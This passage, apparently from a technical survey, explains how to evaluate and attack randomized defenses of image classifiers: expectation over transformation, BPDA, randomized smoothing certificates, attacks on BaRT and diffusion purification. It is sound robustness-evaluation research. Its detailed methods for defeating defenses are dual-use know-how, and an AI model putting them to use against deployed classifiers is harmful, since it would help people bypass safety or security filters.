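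The choice of saved image also has to be independent of the scoring draws. Du and colleagues kept the last image from PGD, and for a variant with adaptive step sizes they kept the one with the highest loss. They also re-scored examples from an earlier attack on diffusion purification and found much higher robust accuracy than its paper had reported. An evaluator with several candidates, for example from restarts, can use one set of draws to pick the best and another to score it. Using the same draws for both would favor candidates that did well on those draws by chance.

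This objection applies to DiffHammer's published procedure, which scores each iteration on draws that the attack has not yet used, but then returns the lowest score from any iteration. Suppose p stays at 0.98 throughout. A test with ten draws then has an 18% chance of including a mistake, and 20 such tests have a 98% chance of including at least one. If the paper's results were calculated this way for each image, the accuracies are too low, especially those over ten draws. The comparison between attacks is more reliable than the absolute figures if all the attacks were scored by the same rule.

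Repeated-try accuracy measures robustness to a persistent attacker, who needs only one mistake, and it requires a fixed image and a fixed number of submissions. If any mistake during the attack counted, the number of checks would depend on how long the attack ran. A white-box attacker also runs those steps on a private copy of the defense, where mistakes don't get an image past the real filter.

### Averaging labels, probabilities or logits

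A defense that combines several draws can count their labels, average their class probabilities, or average their logits, which are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. These three rules define different classifiers, so the result also depends on which one the defense uses.

One very confident mistake can outweigh two less confident correct answers when a defense averages probabilities or logits, but not when it counts labels. In an example with two classes and three draws, each draw's margin is the logit of the correct class minus that of the wrong one. If the margins are 2, 2 and −6, the correct label wins the vote two to one and has an average probability of 0.59, but the average margin is −0.67, so averaging logits gives the wrong label. If the margins are 0.5, 0.5 and −3, the correct label still wins the vote, but its average probability is only 0.43, so averaging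 probabilities gives the wrong label too.

Most earlier random-transformation defenses took a majority vote over the random draws. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged probabilities instead and found that this worked better for their own defense. Du and colleagues average logits, so their 50-draw scores are neither majority-vote accuracy nor average accuracy on single draws. A paper should therefore state both the rule for combining draws and the number of draws, since testing a defense with 50 draws when the deployed version uses one evaluates a different classifier.

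The attack has a rule of its own as well, because it has to combine the draws into one loss. Let f(x; r_j) now be the logits on draw r_j, L the loss and s the function that turns logits into probabilities. Standard EOT averages the losses of the individual draws, while an attack that matches a probability-averaging defense takes the loss of the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L\big(f(x+\delta; r_j),\, y\big) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad L\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s\big(f(x+\delta; r_j)\big),\, y\Big).$$

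The difference matters because the usual cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, has no upper limit. If a draw already gives the wrong label, lowering the correct label's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to that draw's loss but doesn't change its vote. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 on another draw adds only 0.4, but changes that draw's vote if there are two classes. An attack that averages losses can therefore keep raising the loss on draws that are already wrong instead of changing more votes.

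In Sitawarin and colleagues' comparison of four combinations of loss and rule, standard EOT was the weakest. Cross-entropy on the average probabilities did better. The strongest attacks averaged the logits, even though the defense averaged probabilities. One likely reason is that converting logits to probabilities leaves almost no gradient when the network is confident. The attack can therefore use a different rule from the defense, but the evaluator should always score the finished image with the defense's own rule.

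### What randomized smoothing guarantees

In randomized smoothing the vote is the basis for a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove it for an ideal classifier g, which takes an infinitely large vote over the answers of any base classifier f to noisy copies:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; \Pr\left[f(x+\eta) = c\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

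Unlike a finite vote, g is deterministic. If the winning label has probability p > 1/2 under the noise, setting p_B to 1 − p in the earlier formula gives a certified radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would make an attacker's change δ most damaging. Among all classifiers that give the winning label with probability p around x, the worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, moving the image by δ lowers the probability of the winning label to

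$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This lower bound stays above one half exactly when δ is shorter than R. At σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, the radius is 0.32, and a change of length 0.2 can lower the probability to 0.69 at worst. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is valid when only p is known about f. A real network is not the worst case, so its label may hold well beyond R.

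To estimate p, the certification procedure first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. It then classifies another 100,000 copies and calculates a lower confidence bound on that label's probability. It uses separate samples for the same reason that re-scoring uses new draws, because a label chosen for doing well on some draws would look too good on those same draws. If the lower bound is above one half, the procedure puts it into the formula and returns the label with a radius. Otherwise it abstains. With the error rate α set to 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance that it returns a label and radius that are not valid for g.

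The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is α^(1/n). At σ = 0.25 this allows a radius of at most 0.38 with 100 copies and 0.95 with 100,000, so a thousand times more computation gives two and a half times the radius. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize, even though Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy images. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the procedure labels correctly, without abstaining, and certifies to at least that radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%, with σ = 0.25 and 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At a radius of 3.0 it was 12%, with σ = 1.00 and 44% accuracy on unaltered images.

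Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with the hardware of the time. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would have taken about 64 days. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of them. The 49% therefore has a sampling error of about ±4.4 points, even though each certificate is rigorous.

Everyday predictions take much less computation because they don't require a radius. With 100 copies, one prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstains unless the leading label's margin over the second is statistically significant. If all 100 votes go to two labels, the split must be at least 67 to 33. At α = 0.001 and σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of unaltered images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

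The certificate covers the ideal classifier g, while users receive answers from a finite vote. An attacker can exploit this gap by finding a change within the certified radius that brings the two leading labels close to a tie. The procedure will then abstain most of the time, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to block a service. An attacker can also keep trying for a wrong label, since each prediction inside the radius can differ from g's label with a probability of up to α. For α = 0.001, the chance of at least one wrong label is at most 1% over ten tries, but the bound rises to 63% over 1,000 tries.

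For a given smoothed classifier, norm and budget, the true robust accuracy is at most the accuracy measured under attack, apart from sampling error, and at least the certified accuracy. The certified lower limit holds against any attack within that budget, as long as the noise is Gaussian and the attacker can't predict it.

Ranking a certified accuracy of 49% against another defense's 60% under PGD makes no sense, especially when the norms differ. For example, a certificate computed from 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.25 cannot cover the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, because that budget allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74.

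## Computing attack gradients through random transformations

Most randomized defenses have no certificate, so their scores depend on how well the evaluator attacks them. A white-box attacker can compute gradients through the whole defense, but each random draw gives a different gradient, and some transformations give no useful gradient. How the evaluator handles these two problems can change measured accuracy by more than 60 percentage points.

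### Averaging gradients over random draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for one change that works for most draws by raising the average loss over all possible draws r. The method relies on the fact that the gradient of an expectation equals the expectation of the gradient:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f(x; r), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\nabla_x L(f(x; r), y)\right]$$

For a defense with a finite number of possible draws, such as the 12,528 patterns of random resizing and padding, this is the ordinary rule that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. It also holds for continuous randomness, such as Gaussian noise, as long as the loss changes smoothly enough with the input. The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient by averaging over m sampled draws, and the PGD update becomes

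$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(f(x^{t}; r_j), y)\right)\right),$$

where r_1 to r_m are new draws at every step. The draws have to be new. Athalye and colleagues found that the strongest attack in the original test of random resizing and padding had overfitted to the small, fixed set of patterns it used.

An attack with k steps and m draws per step computes k × m gradients per image, multiplied by the number of restarts if there are any. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compares attacks by this number. One step with 100 draws takes as long as 100 steps with one draw, unless the hardware has enough memory to process the draws in parallel. Using this count makes comparisons between attacks fair, but it doesn't limit how many gradients a real attacker can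 compute.

How many draws are enough depends on how much the gradient varies between them. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied classifiers that average their outputs over several draws. Let μ be the mean gradient over all draws and V the variance of a single draw's gradient, added up over all input values. Averaging over m draws keeps the mean at μ and reduces the variance to V/m. If the classifier is linear in its input and the input has thousands of values, a change of a given ℓ2 length along the estimated gradient does about

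$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + V/(m\|\mu\|^2)}}$$

as much damage, on average, as a change of the same length along μ. For example, if V is 24 times ‖μ‖², the attack is 20% as effective as it could be with one draw, 54% with ten and 90% with 100. The number of draws that the defense averages for its own prediction does not appear in the formula. This agrees with Däubener and Fischer's conclusion that it has no influence on robustness.

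More draws bring the EOT estimate closer to μ, but not to the gradient for the draw that the defense will use. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.17 between the EOT gradient and a diffusion defense's test-time gradient, and concludes that EOT is not sufficient. Only an attacker in the known-randomness setting could follow the test-time gradient. In the example above, even infinitely many draws would give a correlation of 0.2. A low correlation therefore measures how much the attacker would gain from knowing the draw, and EOT may still have estimated the average gradient well.

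### Defenses that fell without EOT

Gao and colleagues tested whether earlier attacks on randomized defenses needed EOT. They repeated five of these attacks with a single random draw per step, and otherwise changed only the number of steps and the step size. Three of the attacks were by Athalye and colleagues and two were by Tramèr and colleagues.

| Defense | Original attack: steps × draws | Success | Steps with one draw each | Success |
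|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 = 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 100 × 40 = 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Gao and colleagues completely broke random resizing and padding with 200 gradient evaluations, where Athalye and colleagues had used 30,000. The comparison slightly favors the newer attack, because Athalye and colleagues had aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label on ImageNet, while Gao and colleagues describe their repetitions as untargeted, so any wrong label counts. Targeted attacks benefit more from precise gradients.

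k-winners-take-all is not a randomized defense. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps whenever a small change to the image alters which activations are largest. Tramèr and co-authors smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over up to 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. The randomness was the attacker's own. Gao and colleagues included the defense because the earlier attack had relied so heavily on averaging. Statistical detection is also an unusual case. It adds noise to an image to check whether its label is suspiciously stable, and here the attack without EOT used just as many gradients as the original.

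Gao and colleagues' explanation is that an iterative attack already averages over draws, because each step uses a new one. If the gradient for one pixel value has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation ten times the gradient's mean, a single draw gives the right sign only 54% of the time. Steps in opposite directions cancel, so after 1,000 steps the value has moved an average of about 80 steps in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 32. It has a 99% chance of having moved the right way overall. An attack that averages ten draws per step gets the sign right 62% of the time and reaches the same 99% after 100 steps, which also requires 1,000 gradients.

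This calculation assumes that the mean gradient stays the same as the image changes, and that the value doesn't reach the limit of the perturbation budget. Steps therefore have to be small when the gradient is noisy, because a few large steps in the wrong direction in a row would take the value to the wrong end of its range, and the projection would erase earlier progress. With ten draws per step, the value in the example moves 25 steps instead of 80, so it needs steps about three times as large to get as far.

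The supplement to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports the same pattern in experiments. PGD without EOT worked best with small steps, while PGD with EOT needed larger ones. Against k-winners-take-all, the two attacks reduced accuracy almost identically for the same total number of gradients.

Averaging across steps probably doesn't explain the result for random resizing and padding. That attack used a step size of 0.1, more than three times the budget of 8/255. With the usual signed update, every step would move each pixel value to one end of its permitted range, so gradients would not accumulate across steps. The gradient from one random draw must already have worked for most other draws. For stochastic activation pruning, the attack used Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average of recent gradients and so partly averages over the randomness, as EOT does.

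Gao and colleagues got the same result in a simpler test, in which they rotated 1,000 ImageNet images by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction and allowed PGD 50 gradients per image. PGD succeeded on every image, whether it took 50 steps with one random rotation per step or ten steps with five.

EOT did help when they increased the randomness. This time they ran targeted attacks on randomized smoothing. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, PGD without EOT still did well if it ran for more steps. At σ = 0.5, 100 steps with ten draws succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw. Smaller steps might have narrowed the gap. The smallest step size they tried was 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the budget, and at that size random movement alone would take a pixel value to the limit in a few hundred steps. The paper also proves, for a simple model, that such defenses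 lose robustness as the classifier learns to ignore their randomness.

### Transformations without a useful gradient

EOT needs a gradient for each draw, but some transformations, such as rounding, don't provide a useful one. For these, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real transformation to compute the prediction and a differentiable substitute to compute the gradient.

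The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Many defenses transform the image into one that looks much the same, so g(x) ≈ x for a transformation g, and the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}$$

In practice, the attacker transforms the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image and applies that gradient to the original.

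Athalye and colleagues stress that the stand-in should replace the transformation only in the gradient calculation. When they also used it for the prediction, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. BPDA can also be combined with EOT. The paper that proposed random cropping also proposed two transformations that are both random and non-differentiable. One drops random pixels and fills them in again, and the other rebuilds the image from patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues defeated both by averaging BPDA gradients over random draws.

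BaRT's designers computed gradients through small neural networks, each trained to imitate one transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues compared these networks with other ways of getting the gradient. They rebuilt BaRT because the original code was not public, and tested it on Imagenette, the ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each draw applied ten transformations, and all attacks used PGD with EOT, 40 steps and ε = 16/255. Without an attack, accuracy was about 88%.

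| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy, all 26 transformations | Accuracy, 21 differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained stand-ins for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, trained stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact for every transformation | – | 26.1% |

Attacks worked better when they computed gradients as if the transformations did nothing than when they approximated the transformations with trained networks. The version of the defense with only differentiable transformations gives the clearest comparison, because the attack can use exact gradients throughout. On that version, approximating the transformations with networks was enough to make the defense look 39 points more robust than it was.

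Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each stand-in had six convolutional layers with small filters, so an output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to 11 positions away. The images were 224 pixels wide, and a random crop can move a pixel much farther than that. Training may also have stopped at a poor solution. The stand-ins had learned from untransformed images, but during the attack most of them received images already altered by other transformations. Finally, the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all ten transformations, so one bad stand-in can spoil the whole gradient.

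This was hard to predict from the training error. All the networks had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.01 means a typical value is off by 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255, while the attacker could change each value by only 16. Even a stand-in with accurate outputs can have inaccurate derivatives. An evaluator who must train stand-ins can first test them on transformations with known gradients, and should be suspicious of them if they do worse than the identity.

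Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that future defenses use only differentiable transformations, since nobody can evaluate the others reliably. In their own defense they replaced rounding with a smooth version,

$$\mathrm{round}(x) + (x - \mathrm{round}(x))^3,$$

for predictions as well as gradients. This makes the gradient exact, but it also changes the defense. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that an attack which requires differentiable transformations departs from the original BaRT. The objection applies to the attack that Sitawarin and colleagues developed next, but not to the 25.2% above, which includes non-differentiable transformations.

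### A stronger attack on a tuned defense

BaRT's weakness might have come from a poor choice of transformations, so Sitawarin and colleagues built the most robust version they could. They tuned the strength or probability of each transformation with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next setting to try. Each trial required training and attacking a network, and one search took about two days. The final Imagenette defense chose 14 of 18 transformation types to apply in each draw and averaged the class probabilities over 20 draws.

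| Attack | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

Their attack changes the loss, the way gradients flow through the network and the way the attack combines successive steps. Let F_j be the logit of class j, averaged over the sampled draws. The loss is

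$$L = \max_{j \ne y} F_j - F_y,$$

the lead of the strongest wrong class over the correct one. As long as the strongest wrong class stays the same, this loss is linear in the logits, so its gradient is a plain average of the gradients from individual draws.

The second change borrows from transfer attacks, in which an attacker creates an adversarial example on one network and uses it against another. A randomized defense presents a similar problem, because the attack must work on random draws it never sampled. The networks were ResNets, whose blocks compute x + h(x), where h is a group of layers and x reaches the output directly through a "skip connection". The skip gradient method multiplies the part of the gradient that passes through h by a constant, here 0.5, which gives the skip connections more weight. The idea is that these connections preserve simple image features that different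 networks, or different draws, have in common. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried three other methods from transfer attacks, but these generally weakened their attack.

This table shows accuracy on the Imagenette defense for different numbers of steps and draws, before they added the third change.

| Attack | 50 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 10 draws | 800 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
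| Standard EOT | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| Cross-entropy on mean probabilities | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| Linear loss on mean logits | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Linear loss with skip gradient method | 80.1% | 63.8% | 51.7% | 59.6% |

The third change is aggregated momentum. An attack with momentum moves along a velocity v, a weighted sum of past gradients, instead of the latest gradient alone. Aggregated momentum keeps B velocities with different damping constants μ_b and moves along their average. If Ĝ is the gradient estimate at the current step and γ the step size, the update is

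$$v_b \leftarrow \mu_b v_b + \mathrm{sign}(\hat{G}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{\gamma}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} v_b,$$

after which the attack brings the image back within the budget. A velocity with a damping constant of 0.9 mostly reflects the last ten steps, and one with 0.99 the last 100. With ten draws per step, the second rests on about 1,000 draws but costs only ten new gradients per step. The drawback is that the older gradients come from earlier versions of the image and may be out of date. With a single velocity, the results depended heavily on the constant, and the best value changed from one setting to another. Combining six avoided that choice, and any number from four up worked about equally well.

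Momentum made the largest difference. The full attack, which combined momentum, the new loss and the skip gradient method, reduced accuracy to 6.3%. Momentum alone reduced it to 23%, though more slowly than the full attack. The new loss and the skip gradient method without momentum reduced it only to 51%.

A draw includes the order of the transformations as well as their strengths, and Sitawarin and colleagues used a single random order for all draws within a step. This biases each step's gradient toward that order, but the next step uses another, and the gradients within a step agree more. This change alone lowered the defense's accuracy under standard EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%. Every attack in the paper used it except the standard EOT baseline, so some of the baseline's apparent weakness comes from varying the order within a step rather than from its loss.

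To explain the differences, the authors measured how much the signs of the gradient varied between draws. The variance per pixel value is 0 when all draws give the same sign and 1 when both signs are equally likely. It was 0.97 for standard EOT, and using a single order of transformations lowered it to 0.94. If all pixel values were equally noisy, a draw would match the more common sign 59% of the time before the change and 62% after it. Attacks with lower variance were also stronger in the paper's other comparisons. The linear loss had the lowest variance of the three losses, and the skip gradient method reduced it further.

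AutoAttack did worse than plain EOT on both datasets, partly because it stops at the first misclassification. It also has a mode for randomized defenses, which uses two gradient attacks and 20 draws per step. On Imagenette, accuracy on the images from this mode was 88.6%, almost the same as with no attack.

Sitawarin and colleagues also compared their defense with adversarially trained deterministic networks. On Imagenette, two such networks kept 37.1% and 33.2% accuracy under attack, while the randomized defense kept 6.3%. On CIFAR-10, they kept 45.3% and 46.9%, compared with 29.9% for the randomized defense.

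Adding adversarial training to the randomized defense raised robust accuracy to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but barely helped on Imagenette, where it reached 8.7%. The likely reason is that the training examples were too weak. Training used 50 steps of the new attack, five times the usual number, but the attack needs more than 1,000 steps before its results level off. When an attack needs this many steps, adversarial training against it also takes a lot of computation.

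### Why EOT can be both unnecessary and insufficient

Gao and colleagues broke several defenses without EOT, while Sitawarin and colleagues found that EOT was far from enough. These findings are compatible because the defenses they tested differed in how noisy the gradients were. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT with at most six transformations, while Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned Imagenette defense applied 14.

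A result from optimization theory makes this more precise. For a smooth, convex problem and a well-chosen step size, the error of gradient descent with noisy gradients after T steps is of order

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where σ² is a bound on the variance of the gradient. The first term is the error that remains even with exact gradients, and the second comes from the noise. Averaging over m draws divides σ by √m, so the second term becomes σ/√(mT). This depends only on the total number of gradients, mT, and it makes no difference whether the attacker spends them on more steps or more draws. The first term favors more steps. In this idealized setting, EOT never helps if the number of gradients is fixed.

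When σ is small, a few hundred single-draw steps are enough, as with random resizing and padding. When σ is large, the noise term dominates, and halving it takes four times as many gradients. An attack then needs much less computation if it lowers σ itself, for example with a better loss, or uses momentum so that each gradient contributes to many steps. In real attacks, the loss is not convex and the updates use gradient signs and a fixed range of step sizes, which may be why EOT still had an advantage against smoothing at σ = 0.5.

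Sitawarin and colleagues' results differ in the same way between datasets. Their attack lowered accuracy by 64 points more than plain EOT on Imagenette, but by only four points more on CIFAR-10. They also tested defenses that used a single group of transformations on Imagenette. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws reduced accuracy to 8.4% for noise, 3.6% for lossy compression, 0.8% for geometric changes and zero for each of the other four groups. Much of the combined defense's apparent strength probably came from the noise that many transformations together add to the gradient.

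### Raising steps and draws separately

An evaluator doesn't know in advance how noisy a new defense's gradients are, so has to test how many steps and draws are enough. This can be done by raising the number of steps k with the number of draws m fixed, then raising m with k fixed, until neither lowers robust accuracy any further. Both need to be varied because an attack with too few steps may not get far enough even with exact gradients, and one with very noisy gradients may gain little from more steps of the same size. The step size needs retuning each time, because a larger m allows larger steps.

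In published tests, the benefit of increasing m levels off at very different points. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that worked much better with five draws than with one, while ten draws added little and took far longer. For *DRIFT*, going from 10 draws to 20 lowered accuracy by 1.1 points at ε = 1/255 but by 6.3 points at 8/255. An evaluator who had chosen m at the smaller budget would have used too few draws at the larger one.

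Small attacks are still common in the literature. Rathbun and colleagues' attack, MIME, combines EOT with a single momentum term. At step i it updates

$$g^{(i)} = \gamma\, g^{(i-1)} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla L_j,$$

where ∇L_j is the loss gradient for draw j. The decay factor γ was 0.5, so the attack remembered only about two steps. It used ten steps and ten draws, or 100 gradients per image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, it left BaRT at 3.4% accuracy with one transformation, 15.0% with five and 43.5% with ten. MIME was the strongest of the three attacks they compared on BaRT, but its closest rival, an ordinary momentum attack, took the same ten steps without averaging over draws and so used far fewer gradients.

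The 43.5% is probably too high. Each step was a tenth of the budget, so with signed steps a pixel value could reach the limit only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. At 54% or even 62% agreement per step, that would almost never happen. The rise from 3.4% to 43.5% may therefore reflect noisier gradients as much as a stronger defense.

An attack can pass the test and still be too weak. On the tuned Imagenette defense, standard EOT had nearly leveled off. Four times as many steps lowered accuracy by less than two points, and more draws did not lower it at all. An evaluator would have concluded that the defense had a robust accuracy of about 70%, when another attack could reduce it to 6.3%. Attacks with the linear loss were still improving with more steps and with more draws. The test shows only whether more steps or draws would strengthen a given attack, so the evaluator has to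 repeat it with other losses and with momentum.

The defense "Ensemble everything everywhere" is a more recent example of how much those other changes can matter. It combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions with predictions from several layers of the network. Its aggregation rule, CrossMax, rescales the scores and then takes the third-highest score for each class. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255.

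AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy, and PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. The largest drop, to 32.6%, came from computing the attack on a copy of the defense that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, and testing the resulting images on the real defense. EOT lowered accuracy only a little further, to 27.5%. With more steps, up to 100 draws and a different loss, it fell to 11.3%. The copy replaced CrossMax in the prediction as well as the gradient. That approach had worked badly for Athalye and colleagues, so an evaluator should try it both ways, replacing the component in both places and in the gradient alone.

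Plots of the loss around an image showed why the attack needed several changes. The loss was full of sharp spikes when new random draws were used at every point. Fixing the draws made it smooth but left a local minimum where an attack could get stuck, and averaging over draws removed only some of the spikes. In a separate check on 32 images, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain beyond 100 draws, although a sample that small could easily miss a difference of several points.

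Another test checks whether an attack is strong enough without comparing it to other attacks. The evaluator replaces the network's last layer and trains the new one so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget. An attack that fails to find one is therefore too weak. The attack from the defense's original evaluation succeeded in only 60% of cases. This test would have shown that the attack was too weak even if more steps and draws had not improved it.

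An attack can also look stronger than it is. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues ran an attack in several stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, who designed the defense, found the error. In the corrected version, one program saves the attacked images and an independent program evaluates them against the original images and the original defense.

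## Attacking diffusion purification with exact gradients

Diffusion purification is hard to attack with gradients because each prediction runs a large network about a hundred times and can add new noise every time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known defense of this kind, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. In later evaluations, which used better gradients and more of them, DiffPure's robust accuracy was mostly between 42% and 56%.

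### From noise to label

A diffusion model estimates the noise in a noisy image. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, typically in 1,000 steps. Purification adds a moderate amount of noise to the submitted image, then runs only the last part of this process.

The defense adds the noise all at once:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{a_{t^*}}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_{t^*}}\,z$$

Here x is the submitted image, z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and t* is the chosen time. The number a_t falls from 1 toward 0 as t grows, so a later time adds more noise and keeps less of the image. DiffPure uses t* = 100 out of 1,000. With the standard schedule, a is about 0.90 at that time, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.32 if pixel values run from −1 to 1. On that scale the attacker can change each value by 0.063, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.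 An attack can still survive because the noise is random and mostly cancels out.

The reverse process then takes 100 steps. In DDPM, a widely used sampler that is nearly equivalent to DiffPure's own, each step is

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,n(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t,$$

where n(x_t, t) is the network's estimate of the noise, β_t is the noise variance that belongs to step t, and σ_t sets the amount of new noise z_t. One random draw therefore consists of the noise added at the start and the noise added on the way back, more than 300,000 random numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. Another sampler, DDIM, adds no noise on the way back, so only z is random. Liu and colleagues point out that DiffPure classifies a single purified image, so one draw decides the label.

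The choice of t* is a compromise, since too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much destroys the image. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off with a five-step DDIM sampler. Raising t* from 100 to 150 increased robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.4% to 87.9%.

### Why the gradient does not fit in memory

An attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the submitted image. The chain rule gives it one step at a time, starting from the purified image and working back:

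$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}$$

To calculate the last factor, the software needs the output of every layer of the diffusion network at that step. It normally keeps these outputs, known as the computation graph, until it has finished the gradient, so memory use grows with the number of steps. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 reverse steps into 40 GB, but DiffPure uses 100.

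Many early evaluations used BPDA to avoid the problem, usually by treating purification as if it returned the image unchanged. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 81.5% accuracy under this attack and GDMP kept 75.6%. An attack that used gradients through a shortened version of the purification reduced GDMP's accuracy to 24.1%.

The original DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method instead. This method treats the reverse process as a differential equation and solves a second equation in the opposite direction to get the gradient. It uses little memory because only the result and noise from the first run have to be kept. The gradient is exact in theory, but a computer solves both equations in finite steps, and the resulting numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

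To compare adjoint gradients with exact ones, Lee and Kim replaced DiffPure's reverse process with a deterministic ten-step version, short enough for ordinary backpropagation. The defense's accuracy under PGD was 70.5% with adjoint gradients and 36.0% with exact ones. The adjoint method also overstated the robustness of SODEF, a defense that uses differential equations but no diffusion model. The network scored 53.7% without SODEF. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.8%, but the score with exact gradients was 49.3%, so the defense had made the network less robust.

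### Shorter chains and substitute losses

Lee and Kim's own workaround, the surrogate process, removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes gradients through this shorter chain, and the evaluator tests the resulting adversarial examples on the full defense. The attack weakens as the chain gets shorter. When DiffPure used 100 steps, its accuracy was 46.8% under an attack through 20 steps, 50.1% through ten, and 62.9% through four.

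Against the deterministic version, however, four steps worked almost as well as the exact gradient (36.4% compared with 36.0%). The difference probably arises because DDPM purifies badly in a few steps, so an attacker who shortens its chain too far is attacking a poor approximation of the defense. Li and colleagues found that DDPM's accuracy on unaltered images fell to 68.8% with five reverse steps and 29.1% with two, while DDIM still reached 91.8% with one.

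DiffAttack (Kang, Song and Li) changes the loss as well. It adds a term that measures errors in the intermediate images, so the attack also gets a signal from the middle of the chain. It splits the chain into segments to save memory. Du and colleagues, whose MEFA attack competes with DiffAttack, argue that the resulting gradient is only an approximation, and that the code still relies on the adjoint method for DiffPure's sampler. Somewhat inconsistently, the same paper also counts DiffAttack among earlier works with exact backpropagation.

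### Gradient checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient without storing the whole computation graph. During purification, the attacker saves only the image x_t and the noise z_t at each step. In the backward pass, the attacker loads one saved image at a time, recomputes that step and its layer outputs, multiplies the gradient by the step's derivative, and discards the outputs. Memory therefore holds the computation graph for only one step at a time, regardless of the number of steps. Storage for the saved images and noise grows with the number of steps, but 100 steps on CIFAR-10 take only about 2.5 megabytes.

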